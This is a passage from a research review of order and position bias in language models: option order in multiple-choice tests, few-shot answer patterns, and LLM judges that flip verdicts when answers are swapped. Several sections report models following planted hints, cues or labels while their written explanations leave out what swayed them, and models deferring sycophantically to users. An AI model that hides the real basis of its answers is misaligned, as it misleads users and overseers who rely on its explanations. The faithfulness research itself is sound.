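To remove the effect of such habits, Ovcharov showed the same options four times, with the correct answer in each of the four places in turn and the others in the same relative order. Suppose a model picks the first place 92% of the time, the second never, the third 7% and the fourth 1%, regardless of what the options contain. Its accuracy with the correct answer in each place will match those percentages, so its average accuracy will be 100 / 4, or 25%. Any pure place preference gives the same average, because the shares must add up to 100%. An average above 25%, allowing for sampling error, must therefore come from the content of the options.

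Ovcharov ran this test with three models on 400 questions, after excluding those that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could often answer blind. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, too close to 25% to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2% and did about equally well wherever the correct answer was placed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the end of the list: it was right 12.2% of the time when the answer was first and 65.0% when it was last. It still used the content, since its average of 35.7% was above chance.

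Ovcharov also replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and then with digits. With all three sets of labels, Sonnet picked the first option between 9.0% and 9.8% of the time, while it picked the last between 31.0% and 47.7% of the time. Ovcharov concludes that the bias on these questions is mainly about position, contrary to what Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo. But shuffling the labels would be a better test, because the new labels kept their natural order and a model that avoids the first label of any series would produce the same results.

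### The size of the bias in newer models

Li and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four places on MMLU questions and on translations into four other languages. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores for its best and worst places. In every column but the first, the prompt asked the model to think step by step. The numbers after "Qwen3" are sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

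| Model | English, answer only | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
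| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Larger models tend to be less biased, and the smallest model has some of the largest gaps, but the trend is not consistent. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly in English, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of almost 21 points in Chinese. The gap is only a minimum for the share of questions where order made a difference, so a small gap, like a small lean, can hide many flips.

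Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found almost no effect of option order on the US law school admission test, which has five options per question. Ku tested eight models, all of which reason before answering, on 1,037 questions with the options in their original order and shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 98.7%, with only five questions changing between right and wrong. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 56.7% and 57.5%, but 308 questions changed, 150 from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right.

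Ku attributes the small model's changes to random variation. That is plausible, since the same model gave five identical answers to only 35% of the questions when Ku repeated them without shuffling. The even split between gains and losses is weaker evidence, because shuffling moves some correct answers into favoured places and others out of them, so gains and losses would roughly balance even for a biased model. Ku also found that no model chose some letters significantly more than others, which is better evidence against an overall preference. However, Ku counted only changes between right and wrong answers, which leaves out switches from one wrong option to another.

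Other hard tests have produced larger effects. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reordered the options in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and most scores moved by more than five percentage points, or about ten questions. Models did best when the correct answer was always first. The top models in Ku's study were nearly always right, so they were probably rarely unsure enough for the order to change their answers.

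### Explanations of multiple-choice answers

Most of these experiments cannot show whether explanations mention order, because the models gave only a letter or the researchers read the probabilities directly. The method can also affect how large the bias looks. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-letter probabilities with the answers that models wrote and found the written answers more robust.

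Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked models to explain their reasoning before answering, hoping this would reduce the effect of order. InstructGPT's accuracy fell on all five sets of questions, by 1.4 to 6.9 points, while GPT-4's rose on four and fell on one. When they examined the mistakes, they found that explaining often led the models to pick whichever of their top candidates came earlier in the list. They did not count how many explanations mentioned the order.

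Zheng, Zhou and colleagues instead warned GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and told it to consider them without bias. The spread in its accuracy across the letters was 6.1 points with the warning and 5.5 without it.

We found no study that asked models to justify multiple-choice answers, reordered the options and counted how many justifications mentioned the order. The closest is *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open models that reason before answering. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only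 28.6% of the final answers, so the rate depends heavily on which text researchers check.

These rates may be a poor guide to how often explanations mention order. A model can point to a planted hint because it is something extra in the prompt, but a model that sees only one order has nothing to compare it with. The step-by-step runs by Li and colleagues are the kind of material needed for a direct count, because they contain written reasoning for the same questions with the correct answer in each of the four places.

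## Worked examples whose correct answers all sit in one place

People often give a language model a few solved examples before their question, which is called a few-shot prompt. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they can also contain an unintended pattern. Suppose a teacher writes three sample biology questions and happens to put every correct answer at B. A model that picks up on this may choose B for the fourth question too, and then give a biological reason for it.

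In the multiple-choice tests without examples, models' answers were already biased toward some letter or position. When the correct answers in the worked examples all sit in one position, the prompt creates the bias, so researchers can choose its direction and remove it by varying where the correct answers appear.

### The pull of the examples' answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a few film reviews labelled Positive or Negative and asked it to label new ones. Changing only the order of one set of four examples could raise the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

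They traced much of this to two tendencies. The model favoured the most frequent label in the examples and the labels that came near the end. They call the second tendency recency bias, though it concerns the last example rather than the last option in a list. Recency bias could be the stronger of the two. When three Positive examples came before one Negative example, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative, although only half of them were.

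Their correction, called contextual calibration, estimates the lean by giving the model an input with no content:

1. Keep the examples, but put "N/A" where the new review would go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8% and Negative 38.2%.
2. For a real review, divide each label's probability by its "N/A" probability. Suppose the model gives a review 58% Positive and 42% Negative (invented numbers). The results are 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10.
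3. Rescale them to add up to 1, which gives 46% Positive and 54% Negative. The answer changes to Negative.

With two labels, this correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three contentless inputs. With four examples, the correction raised the small model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest version of GPT-3, which started higher, improved from 93.6% to 94.3%. PriDe, the later correction for letter preferences, also divides by an estimated lean, but estimates it by reordering the options of real questions.

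Some recent models still favor the label that appears most often in the worked examples. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found this bias in a family of open models, though it was weaker in the larger ones and in those trained to follow instructions. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read medical images and found that they called more new skin lesions malignant as the share of malignant lesions among the examples rose.

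That response is sometimes reasonable. If most of the examples are malignant, malignant lesions may be common among these patients, and a careful doctor would take that into account. The letter in front of a correct answer carries no medical information, so it allows a cleaner test of bias.

### The "answer is always (A)" design

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. The researcher takes a few-shot prompt and reorders the options in each example so that the correct one is always (A). If an example asks "Which gas do plants absorb?" and lists "(A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide", the researcher swaps the two options, and the example is still correct. The researcher then asks new questions after these examples and again after examples whose correct answers are in mixed positions, and checks whether the model chooses (A) more often after the reordered examples and whether its reasoning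 mentions the pattern.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) summarises the original finding that, after worked examples whose correct answer was always (A), models wrote reasoning that justified (A) on a new question. Because (A) is also the first option listed, this design cannot separate label bias from position bias.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, repeated the test with 14 examples on a model from Anthropic. They rearranged the reasoning in the examples to match the new order of the options. They also left out test questions whose correct answer was (A), because a model following the pattern would have answered those correctly.

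The pattern lowered the model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points when it answered directly, but by only 1.2 points when it reasoned first. The researchers found no mention of the pattern in the reasoning they read, but this is poor evidence of unfaithfulness, because the pattern had at most a small effect when the model reasoned.

A second test in the same study provides stronger evidence. The researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy with reasoning fell by 21.3 points, and again the reasoning never mentioned the suggestion.

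Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the original study found a larger drop with reasoning than they did. They suggest that differences in the models, the questions or the layout of the prompt could explain this. In two of their four question sets, the questions had only two options, so leaving out the (A) questions removed half of each set. Chua and colleagues dropped the always-(A) test because it did not bias GPT-3.5 enough to measure.

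The effect also varies among newer models. Li and colleagues gave models five ready-made examples whose correct answers were unevenly spread over the answer letters. The examples increased position bias in two Qwen3 models and in DeepSeek-V3.2 when they answered directly, but had a marginal effect on DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. When the examples included reasoning, position bias was low throughout.

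### Three medical examples with the answer at B

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a version of the test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with five options. The model saw three solved examples, then had to give one to three sentences of reasoning and the letter of its answer.

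In the control condition, the correct answers to the three examples were at A, D and E. In the other two conditions, they were all at B. The correct answer to the test question was also at B in one of those conditions and at a different position in the other.

| Model | Accuracy, mixed examples | Examples at B, correct answer at B | Examples at B, correct answer elsewhere | Chose a wrong B | Explanations mentioning position |
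|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 86% | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 80% | 97% | 1% | 0% |

The three models wrongly chose B about as often as they would have if their mistakes followed no pattern. When the correct answer was not B, they made 19 mistakes in total and chose B in five of them. An even spread across the four wrong options would also have put about five at B.

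There is no sign of a bias towards B, so the explanations did not hide one. An explanation is not unfaithful for leaving out something that had no effect, and the 100% figures in the last column are therefore not evidence that three leading models conceal their use of position.

Afolabi and colleagues describe the influence of position on Gemini as minimal, but Gemini scored 80% when the correct answer was at B and 97% on the same questions when it was elsewhere. At least 17 questions must have gone from wrong to right when the answer moved away from B, and at most three the other way, which is far too uneven to be chance. Gemini may have been avoiding B. The repeated letter in the examples may have caused this, or Gemini may do worse at B whatever the examples show. Running all 100 questions with the correct answer at B, after examples with answers in mixed positions, would help distinguish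 these explanations. If Gemini was avoiding B, its failure to mention position is a more serious omission.

The study is also too small to rule out a weak effect. Two wrong Bs in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The pattern was weak too, since three answers placed at random among five options would all fall on the same letter about one time in 25. And the questions were easy for these models. If order mostly affects answers that a model is unsure of, as the multiple-choice studies suggest, the pattern had little chance to change their answers.

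The zeros in the last column come from a keyword search for phrases such as "position B", "biased position" or "because" followed later by "choice". The search could have overcounted, since it matches "option B fits best", which only identifies the answer. It could also have missed a real admission such as "the earlier answers were all B", which contains none of the phrases. The researchers read a random sample of 30 outputs and agreed with the search on all of them, but a sample that size could contain no admissions even if the true rate were nearly 10%.

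### Explicit hints on the same questions

The same models were easy to sway when Afolabi and colleagues replaced the examples with a line in each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Explanations mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
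| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Here, failing to mention the hint does count against the explanations. ChatGPT-5 changed its answer on 72 questions and Gemini on 82, and the search found no mention of the hint in any of their explanations. The search may have missed subtle mentions, but only a great many misses would change the result. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it followed the wrong hint in about 80% of cases whether or not it mentioned it.

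Claude mentioned none of the 100 hints that pointed to the correct answer. It had already answered 89 of the questions correctly without help, so the omission matters only for the 11 answers that changed.

Following a hint can also be rational. A user who writes that the answer is B may well know, and these companies train their models to take what users say seriously. But a patient reading a confident medical explanation would still want to know that it began with the hint.

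### Patterns that models follow and sometimes mention

A more visible pattern has a stronger effect than the position of the answer. Chua and colleagues put a black square next to the correct option in each example, then next to a wrong option in the final question. GPT-3.5 chose the marked option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the same wrong options without the squares. The researchers read 55 of the answers that followed the squares and found no mention of the squares in the reasoning.

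Models that reason at length acknowledge the squares' influence more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, considered only cases where the squares had changed the answer, and counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning described their influence. The acknowledgement rate was 17% for a Qwen reasoning model, 25% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35% for a Gemini reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the other models, had a rate of 3%. In one case, the Gemini model wrote in its reasoning that its own calculation favoured (A) but that it had to select the option with the square.

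These rates, like those for planted hints in multiple-choice tests, probably overstate how often the same models would mention an always-(A) pattern, because that pattern adds nothing to the final question.

### Training models to ignore a pattern

Chua and colleagues tried to remove such influences with a method called bias-augmented consistency training. They had GPT-3.5 reason through a question with nothing in the prompt to sway it. They then added a sentence to the prompt suggesting a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to produce its original reasoning anyway. The method needs no answer key because it trains the model on its own reasoning.

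They trained a model on the suggested-answer bias only, then tested it on other biases. They also trained a control model on its own answers to ordinary prompts. The first three rows of the table show how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. The last row shows a flip rate.

| Bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
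|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Black squares in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples in which good bets always won | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Order swap between two texts | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The training's effect carried over to both patterns in the examples, although part of the improvement with the squares also appeared in the control. The training did not make the model more open about its reasons, since the reasoning never mentioned the squares in 30 answers that still followed them afterward. The method makes explanations less misleading because it weakens an influence that they leave out.

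The training method did not reduce the bias caused by swapping the order. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. They also point out that the method needs a neutral version of each prompt, but two texts always have to come in some order. For the always-(A) pattern, examples with mixed answers provide a neutral version.

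Later work has applied the idea to newer models, but mainly against other influences. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' beliefs or comply with disguised harmful requests. They also tried training the model's internal activity, rather than its answers, to stay the same with and without the text added to the prompt. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well.

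The training can have side effects. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes on purpose, so it had partly learned to disregard text it should have followed. *Position* (2026), which supports training models for consistency, acknowledges that such training has increased sycophancy in some controlled experiments.

### Training models to admit a pattern

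Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose when a cue changed their answers, but did not train them to ignore cues. They added cues such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key to a question. A second model then read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. The training rewarded reasoning that made this prediction correct, so a model had to mention a cue that changed its answer and avoid attributing its answer to one that did not.

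Their score reflects both requirements:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

The score is zero if either share is zero. The first share is zero when a model never mentions a cue and the reader therefore never suspects one. The second is zero when a model attributes its answer to the cue every time and the reader believes it, although a plain acknowledgement rate would give that model a perfect score. For Qwen3-235B, a prompt that described the test raised the score by 11.1 points, and the training raised it by 35.9.

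In one variation that failed, Hase and Potts showed a model a question without a cue and rewarded it for explaining in advance how a cue would change its answer. The model could not know which of six cues the test would use, so it discussed one at random. A model that sees its options in a single order has a similar difficulty, because it cannot tell from the prompt that someone will change the order next.

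## Models judging two answers in both orders

Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, rank them on leaderboards and supply preferences for training new models. Human raters can do this work but are slower and cost more. The judge usually compares two answers to a user's question, writes a short justification and names a winner or a tie. A careful developer then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues argued that LLM judges have two benefits: they can handle huge numbers of comparisons, and they explain their verdicts. Those explanations are less useful if they leave out something that decided the verdict.

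### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues made their 80 pairs of similar answers by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Some of the answers were so alike that even people could not tell which was better, so order may often have decided between equally good answers. Order mattered less when the answers came from models of different ability. GPT-4 was consistent on 73.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5's answers with Vicuna-13B's, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model.

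Consistency also depended on the subject, at 86.0% for maths and coding questions but 36.0% for the humanities. A consistent judge can still be wrong. In a separate test on maths problems, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments.

Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to 80 questions, one from Vicuna-13B and one from ChatGPT, in both orders. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the time when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer, with Vicuna winning 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT gave conflicting results across the two orders on 82.5% of questions and GPT-4 on 46.3%, although the prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them.

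GPT-4's conflict rate also depended on the gap in quality between the answers, falling to 5.0% when Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. Its verdicts were unstable mainly when it scored the two answers within a point of each other on a ten-point scale, and fairly stable when the scores were three or more points apart. *Judging the Judges* (Lin Shi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that the quality gap between answers strongly affects position bias, while the difference in length does not.

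These results suggest that order matters mostly when the two answers are hard to separate, but a pair that is hard for one judge may be easy for another. ChatGPT changed its verdict on 52.5% of the Vicuna and Alpaca pairs when the order was swapped, while GPT-4 chose Vicuna 92.5% of the time in either order. Which position a judge favours is also hard to predict. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favoured the second answer in this study and the first in the study by Zheng and colleagues, which used different prompts and answers.

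### Flip rates in newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured flip rates for 17 judges in spring 2026 on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has open-ended questions, and human raters voted on which answer was better. JudgeBench is harder, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The table shows some of the judges.

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
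|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The best judges rarely flip when the answers are swapped, and even these few flips may be chance. About 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on MT-Bench differed from its majority verdict over repeated runs. Two runs in the same order would therefore disagree on roughly 4% of pairs, about as many as flipped after a swap. By contrast, order must explain nearly all of Qwen 3 8B's flips, because it was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with only 0.5% of its verdicts differing from its majority verdict. A developer who only repeated the same prompts would have concluded that it was very reliable.

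Norman and colleagues also report how far each judge's share of wins for the first answer is from 50%, but this figure is hard to interpret. For Qwen 3 8B it is 19.2 points. If a judge never declares a tie, the figure cannot exceed half the flip rate, or about 9.5 points here, so the way the calculation treats ties probably affects it. The flip rates are safer to use, but they describe judges whose built-in reasoning the researchers had suppressed, and the same models might behave differently with it on.

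Flip rates depend on the task as well as the judge. Zarei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, along with two other judges, on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models had each summarised every article, so each judge compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, and it had to name a winner each time. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 28% to 46% of pairs and GPT-OSS-120b on 24% to 25%. Across all four judges, flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%.

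The researchers deliberately made the summaries hard to tell apart. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent winner, so the researchers had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length. This cut the longer summary's share to 57%. With less difference in length, the judges may have relied more on position.

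The position the judges favoured depended on where the article was. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the summary next to the article had the advantage. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a primacy bias only when the article came before the summaries, favouring the first summary by a wide margin. When the article came after them, it picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 25.5% of pairs, and whichever came first on 7.2%.

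Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot find a difference in quality. The flipped pairs were about as similar as the others (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means the same meaning), although one might expect them to be more alike if this explanation is right. The result doesn't rule it out, because nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, and two summaries can share most of their wording even if only one includes an important fact.

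JudgeBench is better evidence that order can lead a judge model to pick the wrong answer, because whenever swapping the answers reverses the verdict, one of the two verdicts favors an answer known to be wrong. A reversal doesn't show that the judge preferred the correct answer independently of order, since it may have been unable to distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one.

### Reading the verdict from the first token

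Letting a judge write out its verdict takes time and money, so some software just records whichever verdict label, such as "X" or "Y", the model rates more probable as its first token. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions this way. Other software blocks every token except the labels, which has the same effect. But the model may not have been about to give a verdict. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to starting with "Let's", 3% to "X" and 1% to "Y". The software records a verdict for X, although the model was going to compare the answers first.

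*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this shortcut with the verdicts that five small open models reached when allowed to write. The prompt asked for exactly one character. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always complied, but on JudgeBench the three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the labels.

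The combined results included 924 such pairs. When the researchers read the first token anyway, the verdict flipped on 89.7% of them, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer. In 827 of the 829 pairs that flipped on the first token, whichever answer came first won in both orders. Reading the first token never made the bias look smaller, so Villuri and colleagues suggest treating flip rates measured this way as upper limits.

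Position bias is hard to detect from a judge's accuracy alone. A judge that always picks the first answer averages 50% accuracy over the two orders, the same as a judge that guesses. In seven of ten tests, the two methods differed by at most one percentage point in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B with one set of labels, they differed by 22 points in flip rate.

All the useful comparisons come from one family of small models, because the others complied too often to provide enough cases. The researchers also found no published flip rate obtained from first tokens. The result is therefore a warning about a method rather than a correction to the figures for larger judges. The size of the error is also hard to predict, because small changes to the prompt affect how often a judge starts with a verdict. Changing the labels from "X" and "Y" to "1" and "2" raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B did so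 from 50.6% to 67.6%.

On up to 5.5% of the pairs where a judge started with a label, it went on to argue for the other answer. The first token can therefore mislead even when it is a verdict, and anyone who kept the label and the text after it would have a justification for the answer the label rejected.

### Order within a scoring rubric

A developer can prevent the order of two answers from affecting the judge by having it score each answer separately. However, the prompt often includes a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes each one. The judge therefore still answers a multiple-choice question, and its options are also in a particular order.

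Xu and colleagues gave six open models a five-point rubric in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge without position bias would choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in last place 31.4% of the time and the one in first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time and last place 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120b was close to even. All the models received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depended on the model.

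When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as one for coherence and another for fluency, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. For one judge, moving a criterion within the list changed that criterion's average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

These shifts can change which answer wins. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues scored four answers with the rubric in its usual order, then compared those scores with averages over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. GPT-OSS-120b had little overall preference for any position, but its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Order may not explain all of these changes. Scores from a single order are mostly whole numbers, so several answers can tie for first until averaging separates them.

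Telling the judge to ignore the order of the rubric reduced the measured strength of the bias by only 1%. Having the judge check its score step by step reduced it by 8%, and adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

### What the justifications mention

No published study seems to have counted how often judges mention order when they justify a verdict. *The Silent Judge* is one of the closest substitutes, but it varied the labels attached to the answers, not their order, so it provides evidence about order only by analogy.

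In the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt labeled each text as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

GPT-4o chose the first answer to the factual questions 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" shifted its verdicts by 18 points. On the stories, swapping "human" and "language model" shifted Gemini's verdicts by 22 points. No justification mentioned a label. The justifications instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

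The dates must have changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on the factual questions, and a complete explanation would have mentioned them in those cases. But the format of the answer made an omission likely. The judge had to give the number of the winning text first and then briefly explain why that text was better, and the prompt named correctness and clarity as the things to consider for factual answers. The interviewers in the stocking study likewise asked about the quality of the goods, and the answers they got were about the goods. Other judges mention labels more often, as Qwen3-235B did in the later study by Marioriyad and colleagues.

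The analogy with order is reasonable, since a judge that leaves out a label it could have quoted seems unlikely to mention an order that the prompt never describes. It is still an inference, and many prompts for judging pairs, unlike these, tell the judge not to let order influence the verdict. That instruction raises the subject, so it might make a judge more likely to mention order, but a judge that reported being influenced would also be reporting that it broke the instruction.

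The results of *The Silent Judge* may contain an order effect. GPT-4o chose the first story about 70% of the time after averaging over each pair of exchanged labels. It may have favoured the first position, or the first stories may have been better, and swapping the stories would have shown which.

The justifications for the etiquette answers show that a judge can give opposite verdicts in the two orders without mentioning order, but a few examples don't show how often this happens. Norman and colleagues recorded their judges' written reasoning along with verdicts in both orders and over repeated runs, and they plan to release it. Someone could then find the pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped but not when the same order is rerun, and count how many of the justifications give order as a reason.

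### Swapping, averaging and declaring a tie

The simplest remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Zheng and colleagues recommended this in 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, still does. Judging in both orders this way prevents order from deciding which answer wins, but it discards information, because a tie may mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge was inconsistent.

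Counting contradictory verdicts as ties can also make a judge look better than it is. On the first round of MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (81%). But this figure leaves out ties, including every pair on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with experts 66% of the time, which was still as good as a second human (63%), but its conflicting verdicts had already been replaced with ties.

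An alternative that requires half as many judgments is to show each pair once, in a random order. Over many comparisons, a general preference for the first position then favors neither chatbot. However, the individual verdicts are no more reliable, and nobody can tell which would have changed if the order had been reversed.

If the judge gives scores, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging each answer's scores over both orders. Suppose a judge would give answer X a score of *x* and answer Y a score of *y* on content alone, but adds a bonus *b* to whichever comes first. Averaging adds *b*/2 to both scores, so the difference between them is still *x* − *y*.

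1. With X first, the scores are *x* + *b* and *y*.
2. With Y first, they are *x* and *y* + *b*.
3. The averages are *x* + *b*/2 and *y* + *b*/2, so the difference between them is *x* − *y*, and the bonus cancels out.

Averaging each answer's scores across the two orders removes position bias completely only if both answers gain equally from being shown first. If being first adds two points to X's score and one to Y's, X keeps a half-point advantage after averaging.

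Judging the answers in both orders improved accuracy modestly. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority view of three human annotators. Asking for the scores before the explanation gave an accuracy of 52.7%. Taking six samples with the explanation first raised it to 60.9%, and splitting the six between the two answer orders raised it by another 1.6 points, to 62.5%. For ChatGPT, splitting the samples added 3.1 points. The individual annotators averaged 71.7%.

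Averaging over orders also helped with rubrics, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over ten balanced orders brought scores detectably closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of that improvement, while averaging ten readings in the usual order gave only 8%.

Another approach is to let the judge declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their summary comparisons, and verdicts from the two orders disagreed more often in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rate rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. It picked opposite winners in the two orders on 12.8% of pairs, and on another 26.4% it picked a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its disagreement rate with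 the same layout rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

The option worked better when the judge also compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, such as fluency or informativeness, and wrote an analysis of them before choosing. Combining the option with the analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without either.

Most of that agreement consisted of ties. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. In all eight combinations, they chose a consistent winner less often than without the two additions. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, disagreement fell from 82.2% to 36.4% of comparisons, but consistent winners also fell, from 17.8% to 8.9%. The shift toward ties is an improvement if the summaries were equally good, but nobody checked that with human readers.

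Scoring answers separately prevents their order from affecting the scores, though the items in any rubric still have an order. When ties were excluded, GPT-4's separate scores agreed with human experts about as often as its direct comparisons did (85% for both), but they agreed less often when ties were included (60% against 66%). Separate scores are also too imprecise to distinguish answers of similar quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges' scores for paired good answers differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, while repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points.

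None of these methods makes the justification mention order. Judging in both orders produces two justifications, and when the verdicts conflict, each supports a different winner. If the developer records a tie, neither justification explains it. If the developer averages the scores and one answer wins, they can show users only the justification that agrees with the result, which is as one-sided as before. Users won't learn that order mattered unless the developer tells them that the verdict changed after the swap.

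## Judging experiment designs: opposite reasons for the same text

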